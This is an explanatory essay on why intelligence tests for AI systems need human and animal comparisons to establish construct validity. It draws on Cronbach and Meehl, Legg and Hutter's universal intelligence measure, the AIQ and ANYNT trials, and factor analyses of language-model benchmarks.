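# Why intelligence tests for machines need human and animal comparisons before they can be validated

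## What it means to validate an intelligence test

An intelligence test for machines is a set of tasks that researchers give AI systems to score how intelligent each one is. Validating the test means finding out whether the scores measure intelligence. Psychologists developed the methods for this on tests for people, and AI researchers have more recently begun to borrow them. Part of the work is giving people and animals the same tasks as the machines, because psychologists and biologists already know a good deal about how those subjects differ.

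Suppose a laboratory tries a new test on five AI systems. The newest and largest model comes first, followed by its predecessor, a smaller model, an old chatbot, and a program that answers at random. This order is not enough to show that the test measures intelligence, even though few people who know these systems would object to it. A test of how much text each system has memorised could easily produce the same order, so memorisation is a rival explanation for the scores.

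In psychology, a construct is the property that a test is designed to measure, such as general intelligence or anxiety. Testers cannot observe either of these directly, so they have to infer them from behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a test's scores as measurements of its construct.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the original account of construct validity and contrasted it with simpler cases. For example, an employer may use a test with wooden blocks because people who do well on it turn out to be good workers. The employer has no interest in blocks and needs no theory of what the test measures, because a correlation with job performance is enough.

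Cronbach and Meehl use an imaginary test X to show why validation can require theory. Scores on X correlate 0.50 (where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one) with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat over a failed exam. Cronbach and Meehl then add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, so these results weaken the critic's interpretation. The five AI systems pose the same problem, because their scores might reflect memorised text rather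 than intelligence.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a laboratory's test scores might help a company choose which model to buy and still be poor evidence about intelligence.

Reliability is a separate requirement from validity and is easier to meet. A test is reliable if the same subject, tested twice under the same conditions, gets about the same score. A test must be reliable to measure much of anything, but it may still measure the wrong thing. For example, measuring head circumference with a tape gives very reliable numbers but is a very poor test of intelligence.

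### Kinds of evidence

Evidence from content shows that a test's tasks fairly sample the domain. A spelling test has this evidence if the teacher draws the words at random from the list the class studied. This works when everyone accepts the list. Intelligence has no agreed list of tasks, so an argument from content can only persuade people who already share the test builder's idea of what the list should include.

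Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same construct, as when two anxiety questionnaires rank people in much the same order. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of something else. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire, for example, should not track scores on a vocabulary test. A test needs both kinds of evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 AI benchmarks (standard sets of problems with a scoring rule) and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. So a new benchmark that agrees with older reasoning benchmarks may still be measuring knowledge.

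One of their cases is BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks can also agree because they share a format. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

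A more charitable explanation for the overlap between reasoning and knowledge is that one general ability may drive performance on both, roughly as a believer in general machine intelligence would expect. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate out such a factor. Correlations among machine scores are compatible with both this explanation and the view that the benchmarks are badly made.

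A test also gains support if its scores predict something outside the test. The French psychologist Alfred Binet published the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and its scores predicted how well children did at school. For other test subjects, such as animals, there is no such obvious criterion. Legg and Hutter remark in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if success for animals were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on Earth.

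A known-groups comparison checks whether a test separates groups that people already believe, on other grounds, to differ in the construct. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave showed that church members and people who stayed away from church scored differently on their questionnaire about attitudes toward the church. Cronbach and Meehl explain that attendance was not the standard for a correct score, because the questionnaire was meant to measure attitudes. But if the two groups had scored alike, there would have been serious reason to doubt that it did.

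Failing this check is much more informative than passing it. A hymn quiz would also separate churchgoers from other people, because churchgoers know more hymns, so passing rules out rather little. Too clean a separation is suspicious as well, because real groups overlap. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. The comparison is fair only if subjects of equal ability have the same chance of succeeding on each item whatever group they belong to, a condition called measurement invariance.

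Binet's scale first relied on outside judgements of this kind. Psychologists kept it because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils, and they dropped measures such as reaction time that did not. Fifty years later, the scale had so much other evidence behind it that if a child scored 135 and three teachers called him stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would look for what had misled the teachers or held back his schoolwork. A new test for machines is much nearer to Binet's position in 1905. It has no such evidence to weigh against a surprising result, so its scores need to be checked against an outside standard, as Binet's were against the teachers' opinions.

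### Scoring a task and measuring an ability

Most AI benchmarks don't need human and animal comparisons. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes evaluation of tasks, which measures how well a system does a particular job, from evaluation of abilities, which measures what a system could do or learn to do on problems it has never met. If a firm wants German contracts translated, a benchmark made of German contracts samples that task directly. Likewise, nobody has to test children or crows at chess to establish that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, played chess well. But playing chess well doesn't establish that Deep Blue was intelligent, and Hernández-Orallo suggests that the research team really defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

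Human and animal comparisons matter for a claim about intelligence because that claim covers more than the tasks on the test. Developers often move from claims about test performance to claims about intelligence without justifying the step. When a model passes the bar exam, people conclude that it could practise law, but a lawyer's job isn't "to answer bar exam questions all day", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it in a passage quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025). Putting "reasoning" in a benchmark's name encourages the same kind of inference.

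Few developers supply the evidence the larger claim would need. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. According to the summary of its findings in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of the concept being tested or no definition, and slightly under half offered neither an argument nor data to support their validity.

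### Universal intelligence tests

Psychologists have spent decades validating IQ tests, but they validated them on people, so the results don't automatically carry over to machines. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and there is no comparable population of machines. Treating the score as a measure of intelligence also means assuming that the subject doesn't rely only on tricks for answering IQ questions. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that used only such tricks, and it scored fairly well on many IQ tests.

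Some researchers have therefore tried to design a universal intelligence test that could place humans, animals and machines on a single scale. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) says that such a test should work for any biological or artificial system, including those not yet built, whatever its intelligence or speed. The tester should also be able to stop at any moment and still have an approximate score. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) explains that the task stays exactly the same while the tester adapts the interface, so a person might see coloured shapes on a screen where a program receives strings of symbols. The paper also distinguishes universality from validity, because a test can apply to every subject and still fail to measure intelligence.

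The best-known formal starting point is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They based this on what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. An environment is a task in which the agent acts, observes the result and receives rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. Always guessing one head is the best policy with fair coins, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

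Their formula turns the phrase into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

π stands for the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. A human pressing keys on a keyboard counts as an agent. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1. The coin game keeps the total at or below 1 if the prize is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5, while an agent that always guesses two heads is right a quarter of the time, so its V is 0.25.

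K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends somewhat on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The environment's weight in the total is 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit of program halves that weight. The sum over every environment in E is Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

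Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight partly because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all have the same positive weight. The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. A polynomial that continues with 58 fits those four numbers equally well, but a test-taker who answered 58 would lose the mark. Legg and Hutter want agents to earn reward, on average, for guessing the way people do here.

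A toy example with three environments shows how the sum behaves. Suppose the first environment rewards always pressing the left button and has a two-bit program, the second rewards alternating between left and right and has a three-bit program, and the third is a game of chess with a five-bit program. One agent is a simple learner that picks up easy patterns but plays chess very badly. The other is a chess program that plays perfectly and gets a little reward by luck in the other two environments. The rewards are invented, and real programs would be far longer.

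| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Weight × reward | Chess program's reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Alternate | 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.0375 |
| Chess | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03125 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | **0.300** | 1.6 | **0.144** |

The learner scores about twice as high as the chess program because of the weights. With equal weights, the chess program would have scored higher, since it collected slightly more reward, 1.6 against 1.5. With a more realistic program length for chess, say 100 bits, perfect play would add less than a billionth of a billionth to the score. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

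Whether that verdict is right depends on the weights, and careful people disagree about them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start from the same framework as Legg and Hutter but give complex environments more weight. Both proposals are precise, but they could still rank the same agents differently.

In a companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list validity among the properties of a good test and explain it as capturing intelligence "and not some related quantity". They argue that their formula is valid because the informal definition is reasonable and so is each step from it to the mathematics, so the result can reasonably be called a definition of intelligence. This is a fairly good argument from content, but it supports a definition that can't be administered as a test, since no program can compute K in general and no tester can run infinitely many environments.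 A practical test has to use a finite sample and some substitute for K, and Legg and Hutter expect this approximation to introduce flaws that the definition didn't have. We therefore need data to determine whether the scores from such a test still track intelligence.

### Writing the predictions down first

Before collecting those data, the builder should write down which subjects ought to score higher and which results would count against the test. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of stated laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things, and the builder has to publish enough of that network for others to check the predictions.

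For the test with five AI systems, the statement might begin by predicting how the machines will rank, though this prediction is the most likely to come out right for the wrong reasons. It should then cover subjects whose differences are known independently of the test. Adults should clearly outscore Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward of each action in each situation. Rats should do better than random choice and, on tasks that require several steps of planning, worse than most adults. Scores should be only weakly related to how much text a system has memorised. The statement should also list results that would cast doubt on the claim that the test measures intelligence, such as Q-learning matching typical adults across the whole test, or adults doing no better than chance on tasks that the builder considers easy. Finally, it should fix the instructions,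 practice and time that each kind of subject gets, since these are the first things people argue about afterwards.

Predictions should be made beforehand because a failed one is easy to explain away once the scores are in. An investigator can say that the adults were bored, that the rats misunderstood the task, or that intelligence is slightly different from what everyone had supposed. Any of these may be true. Cronbach and Meehl write, "Rationalization is not construct validation." They allow an investigator to revise the theory after a failed prediction, but the revised theory must then be tested on new data.

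Someone building a test on Legg and Hutter's definition would find part of this statement hard to write. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, so the builder can predict near-perfect human scores on the simplest tasks. But Legg and Hutter make no prediction for more complex environments, and they wonder whether a human's universal intelligence might not be "that high compared to some machine learning algorithms". For the harder tasks, the builder would have to state where people should rank relative to the machines, and why, before anyone takes the test.

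## What a ranking of machines leaves open

Test builders usually start by checking whether machines rank in the predicted order. Programs are convenient subjects because they can work through thousands of tasks without tiring or misreading the instructions. In 2011, two research groups published working tests based on the theory of universal intelligence, and both first checked whether a few programs ranked in a sensible order.

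### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, described a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on K, which no program can compute in general, so Legg and Veness generated environments at random instead. They pick random bits until the bits form a complete program, so any particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 2 to the power −10, and any particular eleven-bit program comes up half as often. Simple environments therefore appear more often, in roughly the proportions that the weights call for, and the tester only has to average the rewards:

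$$\text{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{\hat{V}_1 + \hat{V}_2 + \dots + \hat{V}_N}{N}$$

N is the number of programs in the sample, and V̂ is the reward agent π collected in one trial with a program. The subscripts number the programs. An agent that earned 40, −10 and 60 with three programs would score 30.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight symbols. At each step, the agent's action goes onto the program's input tape and the program runs. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the agent's observation. Some programs never stop, so Legg and Veness discard any that need more than 1,000 computation steps to respond. They run each remaining program twice, reversing the sign of every reward the second time, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

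They also looked at a variety of the environments. Programs with fewer than five symbols did nothing very interesting, but at about thirty symbols many environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

Six agents took the test:

| Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action with equal probability |
| Freq | Tracks the average reward of each action, ignores its observations, and usually repeats the best action |
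| Q(0) | Uses standard Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits a reward to the actions that led up to it |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures before acting |

In episodes of 100,000 steps, the scores rose from the top of this table to the bottom, as Legg and Veness expected. In shorter episodes, the agents had less time to learn, so they scored lower. The first five agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its place, apparently because its more complicated model takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to do well on short runs too, but their first attempts failed.

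They then varied the test, giving the programs 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, lengthening the observations, and swapping the positions of the reward and the observation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. In another experiment they let MC-AIXI simulate more futures before each move, and its score rose consistently. Letting it learn a larger model also helped at first, but the gains seemed to level off.

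Legg and Veness wrote that "no empirical test can confirm that a test of intelligence is indeed 'correct'". In their view, an experiment can only confirm that the theoretical model behaves as expected when someone approximates it, and that no insurmountable difficulties arise in doing so.

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiment. His results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of available actions also affected his results somewhat, although Legg and Veness had reported no important effect. Vadinský concluded that the test seems to be reliable but is sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were rather small, so he suspected that the environments were not yet complex enough.

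### A trial with Q-learning

The other group, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), worked from the 2010 proposal for a universal test. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* describes their trial, which used environments that resemble small board games, each with two to nine cells linked by one-way connections. Two characters called Good and Evil move around the cells. The agent gains reward by landing on Good's cell and loses reward by landing on Evil's.

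Good and Evil both follow a fixed sequence of moves. In one example with eight cells, the sequence is 203210200, which means "take action 2, stay put, take action 3" and so on, and it repeats after the ninth move. An agent that works out the sequence can meet Good regularly. Because Good and Evil behave identically apart from the sign of their rewards, an agent that moves at random averages zero reward.

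The researchers compared four agents. The first moved at random. The second, a simple follower, stepped onto Good's cell whenever Good was next to it, and otherwise moved at random while trying to avoid Evil. The third was Q-learning, which started with no information about which character was which. The fourth was an "oracle" that was given Good's next position in advance.

After 10,000 steps in the eight-cell example, the random agent averaged about 0, the follower about 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Q-learning started slowly but later overtook the follower. The researchers then averaged results over 100 environments with three cells and 100 with nine, and found the same general pattern, except that Q-learning took longer to catch up with more cells.

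They also estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a written description of its layout and of the sequence of moves, then multiplying the compressed length by the length of the sequence. Q-learning earned clearly less in the more complex environments, while the other three agents earned about the same everywhere. This result is useful because the estimate predicted how hard an environment would be for Q-learning, the only agent that had to learn it.

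The order of the four agents is a strange one to expect from an intelligence test. The oracle came first, but it is a short rule with access to part of the answer, and nobody would call it the most intelligent of the four. If the scores tracked intelligence, Q-learning should arguably have come first, since it was the only agent that learned anything. The researchers sensibly included the oracle to show roughly how much reward was available, but that makes the expected order a ranking by reward, which tells us little about intelligence. They also tuned Q-learning to the test by trying 400 combinations of its two settings for 1,000 sessions each and keeping the best, so its score reflects some of their work as well as its own learning.

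### What these rankings establish

A bad enough ranking could have discredited either test, but neither test produced one. If Random had beaten MC-AIXI on long runs, for example, Legg and Veness would have had to look for a bug or give up the approach.

The rankings also show that the tests discriminate, meaning that they give different scores to agents that behave differently. Some tests can't do this, such as one whose environment gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Vadinský's replication adds evidence that the scores are reliable for most of the agents.

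Rankings are also good at measuring relative progress. Suppose a programmer has changed an agent and wants to know whether the new version is better. Legg and Veness recommend testing both versions on the same sample of programs, so that neither wins by drawing easier environments. If the new version scores higher by more than the margin of error, the programmer can conclude that it has improved at this kind of task without knowing whether the task measures intelligence.

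A test of a narrower skill could have all of these strengths too. A good typing test distinguishes better typists from worse ones, gives repeatable scores and shows whether someone is improving.

### Why the expected order is weak evidence

Six agents can be ranked in 6! = 720 orders. If AIQ scores were random, the expected order would come up about 0.14% of the time, so getting that order looks like strong support for the test.

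Parts of the order were close to guaranteed, though. The reversed rewards keep Random's score at zero, and any agent that learns at all should beat that. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and Legg and Veness searched for the best settings of each agent, so Q(λ) should never fall behind Q(0) by more than sampling error. Given these two constraints, 60 orders remain. There was also good reason to expect MC-AIXI to come first, because it approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's definition, and AIQ approximates the same definition.

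Even one chance in 60 is small enough to dismiss noise as an explanation. A much stronger rival explanation is that AIQ measures only a narrow learning skill, which is finding out by trial and error which actions bring reward in a small artificial world. Random has none of this skill. Freq has a little, since it learns which action brings the most reward on average. Q(0) learns which action is best in each situation, and Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) learn the same thing more efficiently. MC-AIXI predicts what will happen next and plans for it. Someone who thought AIQ measured only this skill, and not intelligence in general, would predict the same order.

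Bayes' rule shows how much the ranking should change our minds. In its odds form, it says

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{intelligence})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{narrow skill})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the result if the test measures intelligence, and the denominator is its probability if the test measures only the narrow skill. Suppose we start at even odds and the machines have a 0.9 probability of ranking in the expected order under either hypothesis. The fraction is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay even.

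Now suppose that people take the same test and fail to beat Q-learning. If the test measures intelligence, this result would be very surprising, so we give it a probability of 0.05. If the test measures a narrow skill at which simple programs do well, the result would be fairly likely, so we give it 0.6. The fraction is 0.05/0.6, or 1/12. Odds of 1 to 12 mean a probability of 1/13, or about 8%, that the test measures intelligence.

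| Result | Probability if the test measures intelligence | Probability if it measures narrow skill | Probability that it measures intelligence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines finish in the expected order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| People fail to beat Q-learning | 0.05 | 0.6 | 8% |
| People beat Q-learning | 0.95 | 0.4 | 70% |

The numbers are invented, and people can reasonably choose others. Someone who thinks a confusing screen layout could easily hold people back might assign human failure a probability of 0.3 under the first hypothesis, and would end up 33% sure that the test measures intelligence. Someone who began 90% sure would end up 43% sure with the original figures. The human result would still change both people's confidence, which the ranking can't do if the two hypotheses predict it equally well.

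Adding more learning algorithms of the same kind would only help rule out noise. Ten algorithms can finish in more than 3.6 million orders, so seeing the expected order would be even stronger evidence that the result isn't due to chance. But if the added algorithms differ only in how well they learn by trial and error, that order would still be no evidence that the test measures more than this narrow skill.

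A ranking of machines could provide stronger evidence if it included machines for which the two hypotheses make different predictions. For instance, the builder might look for a program that is poor at trial-and-error learning in small worlds but more intelligent than Q-learning overall. If the order of such machines had probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other, observing it would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to about 64%. But it is hard to know without relying on the test that this program is more intelligent than Q-learning, whereas hardly anyone disputes that people are.

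### The first calls for human and animal subjects

The 2010 proposal behind the Q-learning trial listed experiments on people and non-human animals as future work because they would help improve the tests. At that stage, this was more a research plan than an argument that machine results were insufficient. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ended their 2011 paper similarly, calling humans and animals "a very important source of information" about whether the approach could become mainstream.

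*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, a master's thesis from the same project (Insa Cabrera, 2011), makes the argument easier to see by setting out two checks. The first was whether a standard AI algorithm got coherent results on the test. A test that passed this check could still fail the second, which was whether the differences in score between kinds of system matched the real differences one would expect. For the second check, Insa Cabrera gave the same tests to people and to Q-learning.

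A year later, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) explained why the second check mattered. The results with Q-learning had supported using the test to evaluate one specific kind of system, but the researchers still had to show that it could evaluate several kinds and put their scores on the same scale. People who took a version of the test did no better than Q-learning, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

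The project had a precedent for the opposite worry, that a test checked only on people might not measure the same thing in machines. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo and a colleague built the C-test, in which the test-taker continues series of letters. One easy item runs a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. Each item's difficulty is set by a mathematical measure of how complex its pattern is. People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. A psychologist who tested only people might have considered that enough to validate the test. But Sanghi and Dowe's program, which used tricks to answer IQ-test questions, then showed that a good score on similar questions could mean something different for a machine than for a person.

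From this history and their own results, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues concluded in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011) that a test may be valid for people, or for machines, and still be useless for placing the two on one scale.

### A recent test validated on machines

Researchers still validate intelligence tests on machines alone. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) proposes a test that shares its initials with Legg and Veness's but works differently. It combines existing tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or balancing a pole on a moving cart, and estimates how complex each task is and how much it differs from the others. An agent earns a high score by doing well on tasks that are both complex and varied. This approach is reasonable because a plain average lets an agent build up a good score on many easy, nearly identical tasks.

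To check that the score captures intelligence, Pereyda and Holder handicapped neural networks by removing nodes, the simple units that do a network's computing. Larger networks should score higher, and up to about 14 nodes they did. The score rose in a straighter line than the plain average did, which Pereyda and Holder took as a sign that it measures an agent's capacity better. Beyond some point, however, single-layer networks scored lower as they gained nodes.

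This experiment shows how the score changes with network size. To treat that as evidence that the test measures intelligence, we would have to assume that a network with 14 nodes is more intelligent than one with 7, and roughly twice as intelligent if the straight line is to count in the test's favour. The larger network would also score higher on a test of pattern recognition.

Their other experiment tested five systems on a three-dimensional version of the pole-balancing task with unexpected changes, such as a wind that pushes on the objects. Four systems came from outside institutions and had some way of detecting changes and adapting to them. The fifth, Pereyda and Holder's own baseline, had no way of doing either. It had the lowest average score but ranked higher on the new score. Pereyda and Holder suggested that some of the other systems may not generalise as well as people had expected.

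The expected order of the handicapped networks counted in favour of the test, and the unexpected order of the five systems counted as a discovery about the systems. That interpretation may be right, but someone who doubted the test could just as well say that the test had ranked a system with no means of adapting too high. The five scores can't settle this, because nobody had established beforehand which of the systems was more intelligent.

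### Rankings of language models

Far more test results are available for current language models than for the agents of 2011. Hundreds of models have taken dozens of benchmarks, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on others. This looks like the pattern that psychologists have known in people's mental test scores for over a century. They summarise it with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. If one quantity accounts for most of the correlations, they call it a general factor.

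Several studies from 2026 find such a factor in language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one general factor, using 19 models and five benchmarks. The correlations between benchmarks were all positive but varied widely. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, were almost unrelated to scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard general-knowledge questions (a correlation of 0.04). However, some of the study's correlations may rest on as few as five models.

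*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) reports the largest correlations, based on a snapshot of a public leaderboard taken in July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. (A configuration is one model at one setting for how long it reasons, so some models appear more than once.) Four of the benchmarks simulate paid professional work, and the other eight cover things like academic knowledge and following instructions. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu fixed in advance.

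Scores on different benchmarks can correlate across language models even if the benchmarks don't measure general intelligence, because larger models trained on more text improve at nearly everything at once. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size would correlate strongly in a group of schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, because older children have larger vocabularies and bigger feet.

Model size alone can make benchmarks correlate strongly. Suppose that two benchmarks measure separate skills, and that each correlates 0.8 with model size. If they have nothing else in common, they will still correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. Factor analysis of ten such benchmarks would find one large factor, which would be model size.

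Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this idea on 19 reasoning and language tasks from another leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was also 0.64. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) tended to score higher on it. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that parameter count predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Kearns argues that psychologists' factor models suit people better than language models, because people have no counterpart to the strong relationship between a language model's size and its performance.

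So size accounts for some of the correlation between tasks, but something else must connect them too. Parameter count explained about half the variation in scores on the task it predicted best, and only 12% on the task it predicted worst. Even if every task had followed size as closely as the best-predicted task did, size alone would have produced correlations of only about 0.5.

That something could be a general ability, but it could also be the amount of training text, which parameter count measures poorly. Two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts, and a developer who collects more web pages will usually get more algebra, chemistry and computer code together. The model would then improve on tests of all three even if it learned each subject separately.

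Developers mostly don't publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all. When Zhu counted each model only once, the fall was larger, at 24.1 percentage points.

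Adjusting for release date has a limit that better data wouldn't remove. Newer models may really be more intelligent than older ones, in which case the adjustment removes part of what we wanted to measure. Zhu accepts that the part removed contains real progress. But if we don't adjust, we can't separate general intelligence from everything else that improves with each release. Zhu advises people choosing between models to compare those released at about the same time. This is fairer, but it doesn't show whether the higher-scoring model is more intelligent or, for example, was trained on more of the relevant text.

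People are useful here because their abilities don't depend on the same things as a model's. Even a small, old language model has read far more text than any adult. If a benchmark mostly measures memorised text, that model should outscore most adults; if it measures reasoning, most adults should outscore the model. Both interpretations predict the same order for a series of ever larger models, but they predict opposite orders for the old model and most adults.

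## How human test-takers exposed a flaw in one test

The group that tried Q-learning on small board games in 2011 also gave twenty people a short version of the test, called Λone (lambda one). The researchers assumed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so the people should have scored much higher on a test of intelligence. Instead, the people scored slightly lower.

Λone came out of ANYNT (Anytime Universal Intelligence), a project the Spanish government funded from September 2009 to December 2011. According to the project's web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the ultimate goal was a practical way to measure the intelligence of apes, humans and machines. Most of the team were computer scientists, but one member, María-Victoria Hernández-Lloreda, had worked on comparing children with chimpanzees.

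### How the test works

Λone uses the same kind of board as the earlier trial, a graph of cells with one-way connections, and the same two characters, Good and Evil. At each step the subject picks an action, and then the subject, Good and Evil all move at once. Good leaves a positive reward in its new cell, and Evil leaves a negative one. The subject collects whatever is in its own cell, and the rewards disappear before the next step.

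Suppose three cells form a ring and the only actions are "stay" and "move to the next cell". Good repeats the sequence move, move, stay, and Evil does the same from one cell behind. A subject who always heads for Good's current cell finds Good there only on the one step in three when Good stays. On the other two steps the subject meets Evil, which has just moved into that cell, so the average reward is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. A subject who has worked out the sequence can move with Good and earn 1 at every step.

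The test has seven exercises, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. An exercise with n cells lasts 10 × (n − 1) steps, so the shortest has 20 steps, the longest has 80, and the whole test has 350. The researchers allowed about four seconds per action, so the test takes a little over 20 minutes. Good and Evil repeat a random sequence of actions whose average length equals the number of cells. The score is the average reward per step.

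The twenty people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Insa Cabrera expected their intellectual abilities to be above average. The participants saw the cells as coloured squares and the characters as neutral symbols. Their instructions were to collect as many positive rewards as possible and not to hurry, but they had to discover the roles of Good and Evil for themselves. Q-learning took the same twenty tests separately, with the same cells and movements of Good and Evil.

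### The scores

| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.444 | −0.257 |

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared the two averages with an analysis of variance and obtained F(1,19) = 0.461 and p = 0.506. So if people and Q-learning were equally good at the test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time.

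A bare "not significant" would be weak evidence against the test, because a very small trial can miss even a large difference. We also need to know how large a human advantage these data could have hidden. The researchers didn't report this, so the following calculation is ours, from their figures. When a comparison has only two groups, F is the square of the gap divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. The gap is 0.259 − 0.237 = 0.022, so

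$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.022}{\sqrt{0.461}} \approx 0.032$$

With twenty pairs of scores, a 95% interval extends about 2.09 standard errors on either side of the gap:

$$0.022 \pm 2.09 \times 0.032 \;\approx\; -0.05 \text{ to } +0.09$$

This is the plausible range for Q-learning's true lead. A negative lead means people are better, so people like these could be ahead by at most about 0.05, on a scale where random play earns 0 and always landing on Good earns 1. The data therefore rule out a large human advantage. With a standard error ten times larger, the result would still have been "not significant", but people could have been ahead by more than 0.6.

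The test was hard enough to separate the two. In the example from the earlier machine-only trial, the simple follower averaged about 0.5 and the oracle about 0.83, so there was probably a lot of room above both scores. The people's average was about seven standard errors above 0, so they weren't clicking at random.

Both Q-learning and the people did earn less in the more complex exercises, as predicted. The researchers again estimated complexity by compression, this time using only the sequence that Good and Evil followed. Based on the squared correlations, complexity accounted for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and about 7% in people's. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested that the link was weaker for people because they remember earlier exercises, while Q-learning starts each one afresh. It may also be weaker because twenty people differ from one another more than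 twenty runs of the same algorithm do.

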